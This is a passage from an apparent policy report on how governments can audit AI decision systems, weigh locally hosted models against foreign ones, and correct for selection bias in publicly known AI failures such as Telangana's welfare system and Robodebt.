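Honest audits can also mislead buyers if the vendor chooses which results to publish. Suppose a vendor's tool is right 85% of the time, and the vendor commissions five separate audits of 200 cases each. The results will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, and on average the best of the five will show an accuracy of about 88%. If the vendor releases only that one, buyers get a figure about three points too high. Choosing easy test cases could distort the figure far more.

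A ministry can guard against biased audits without finding an auditor free of all interests. The vendor or lender can pay into a common fund, while an audit office or a group of buying countries picks the auditor and decides what to compare the system with. The auditor can also register the test before running it, as the Lahore researchers registered their trials, so that others can tell if the results go unpublished. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* reports that participants at a 2026 meeting of officials from emerging economies recommended funding independent capacity in universities and civil society, and including money for evaluation in AI projects from the start. Evaluators who don't depend on the ministry, the lender or the seller for their next contract have less to lose by publishing unfavorable results.

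If many countries share one auditor, they will all miss any type of error it overlooks, just as countries that share one model are all exposed to its errors. Two audit teams that sometimes repeat each other's work would cost more but catch more errors.

### Models hosted at home

Some governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. In August 2026, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss-based technology organisation, announced pilots that would let five countries build AI applications while controlling where the data and computers are. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reports that UNDP expected to choose countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia within about a month. Pakistan already runs several applications on DFINITY's technology. *Algeria Approves Inter-Ministerial AI Roadmap Built on Sovereign Open-Source Models*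 (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Algeria's ministries agreed in August on a joint plan to use open-source models and national computing power in public services.

The main motives for local hosting are privacy and security. DFINITY's founder, Dominic Williams, warned that a foreign supplier could use a "kill switch" to shut down a country's services. These are good reasons to host locally, but they don't concern the quality of the advice. The criteria Sabin lists for UNDP's evaluation of the pilots include cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding, but not accuracy. Officials' opinions would be a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, since people can be pleased with a tool whose mistakes they never notice. UNDP also helped to launch the programme it will be judging.

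Owning a system also doesn't mean a government can check it. Telangana's system had no identified foreign supplier or lender, but it still cancelled valid cards. When reporters requested the source code under India's right-to-information law, the state refused because the company had "rights over" it. Spain's interior ministry owned VioGén and turned down a free audit. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) calls systems like Telangana's extremely hard to investigate without regulation and transparency, both of which the state had the power to provide.

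The strongest argument for owning the model is that ownership gives auditors access that a foreign supplier might refuse. With the model on a local machine, an auditor can run thousands of test cases, change one detail at a time and read the stored records of past decisions. The ministry can also keep the same version until the test is finished. But an auditor needs only the outputs to measure the error rate, and a good contract with a foreign supplier can guarantee access to them. Local hosting helps most for finding out why the system fails, which takes specialists these governments lack.

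Ownership lets the government, rather than the supplier, decide who gets access, which helps only if the government wants an audit. Openness may matter more than location. If a ministry uses an open-source model and publishes which version it runs and the instructions it gives the model, researchers anywhere can test it without asking permission.

A local model may also give worse advice. If a foreign model is right in 90% of cases and the local one in 85%, the local one makes 50 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. Local control is worth the extra mistakes only if it lets the government find and fix at least that many errors, or if the data are too sensitive to send abroad. Cost is another argument against the most ambitious plans. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that many governments already have too much debt for expensive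 national AI programmes and would do better to help businesses use existing technology. Régis and colleagues warn that a government which builds everything itself risks slower progress and new points of failure. Participants at the Wilton Park meeting reached a similar view and defined sovereignty as having choices and bargaining power rather than owning the hardware.

### Which failures become public

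All these remedies draw on lessons from known failures, which are not a fair sample. Using data from 2016 to 2024, Niu studied when AI failures in ten rich democracies appeared in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. Niu measured government capacity with a United Nations index of how advanced a country's online public services are, and compared each country with itself over time, allowing for a general trend.

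A rise of 0.1 in a country's score on the online services index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year. In years with incidents, better services were not associated with fewer incidents per head. Niu suggests that an administration with smooth digital services absorbs complaints before they become public.

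The evidence is thin. The study covers only 80 country-years, and its main result (p < 0.10) falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A second method gives a stronger result but relies on just six countries. The index comes out every two years, so half of the yearly values are not new measurements. None of the ten countries is poor, so the pattern may not hold for the governments that import most of their AI advisers.

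Niu accepts that even a firm result could mean either that more capable governments make fewer mistakes or that they are better at keeping mistakes quiet. Niu points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Both countries had highly rated digital services, and in both the harm built up for a long time before it became a national scandal.

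Differences in publicity alone can make failures look more common in some states than in others. If 100 serious failures occurred in highly digitised states and 100 in less digitised ones, but the public heard about 10% of the former and 30% of the latter, a reader of the known cases might conclude that failures were three times as common in the less digitised states. The bias could also run the other way. In a country with few reporters and no right to information, perhaps 2% would become public, and that country would look the safest.

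Faults in Indian welfare systems are relatively visible because people there have the means to expose them. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* describes a campaigner who learned through an information request that the government had not piloted a system for checking workers' attendance by photograph. In the state of Haryana, a family database recorded living people as dead and cut off their benefits. The same errors could happen in many countries without becoming public.

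The other cases have the same selection bias. Amnesty International investigated Serbia, Human Rights Watch investigated Jordan, and reporters with access to a national survey rebuilt Kenya's model. Such investigators mostly hear from people who have lost something. Wrongful approvals and slightly slanted chatbot briefings seldom reach them, so known cases probably exaggerate the share of AI errors that are wrongful refusals. These cases also can't show how often officials over-rely on machines, because nobody investigates an office where the official caught the mistake.

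Participants at Wilton Park recommended that governments let staff report failures and near misses without punishment. Under such a scheme, Serbian social workers who were afraid of the ministry could have reported more. The scheme would still miss errors that nobody had noticed, and estimating those requires a random sample of decisions. If an audit office checked a sample every year and published the error rate whether or not it embarrassed the ministry, people could judge whether a lack of reported failures meant few errors.
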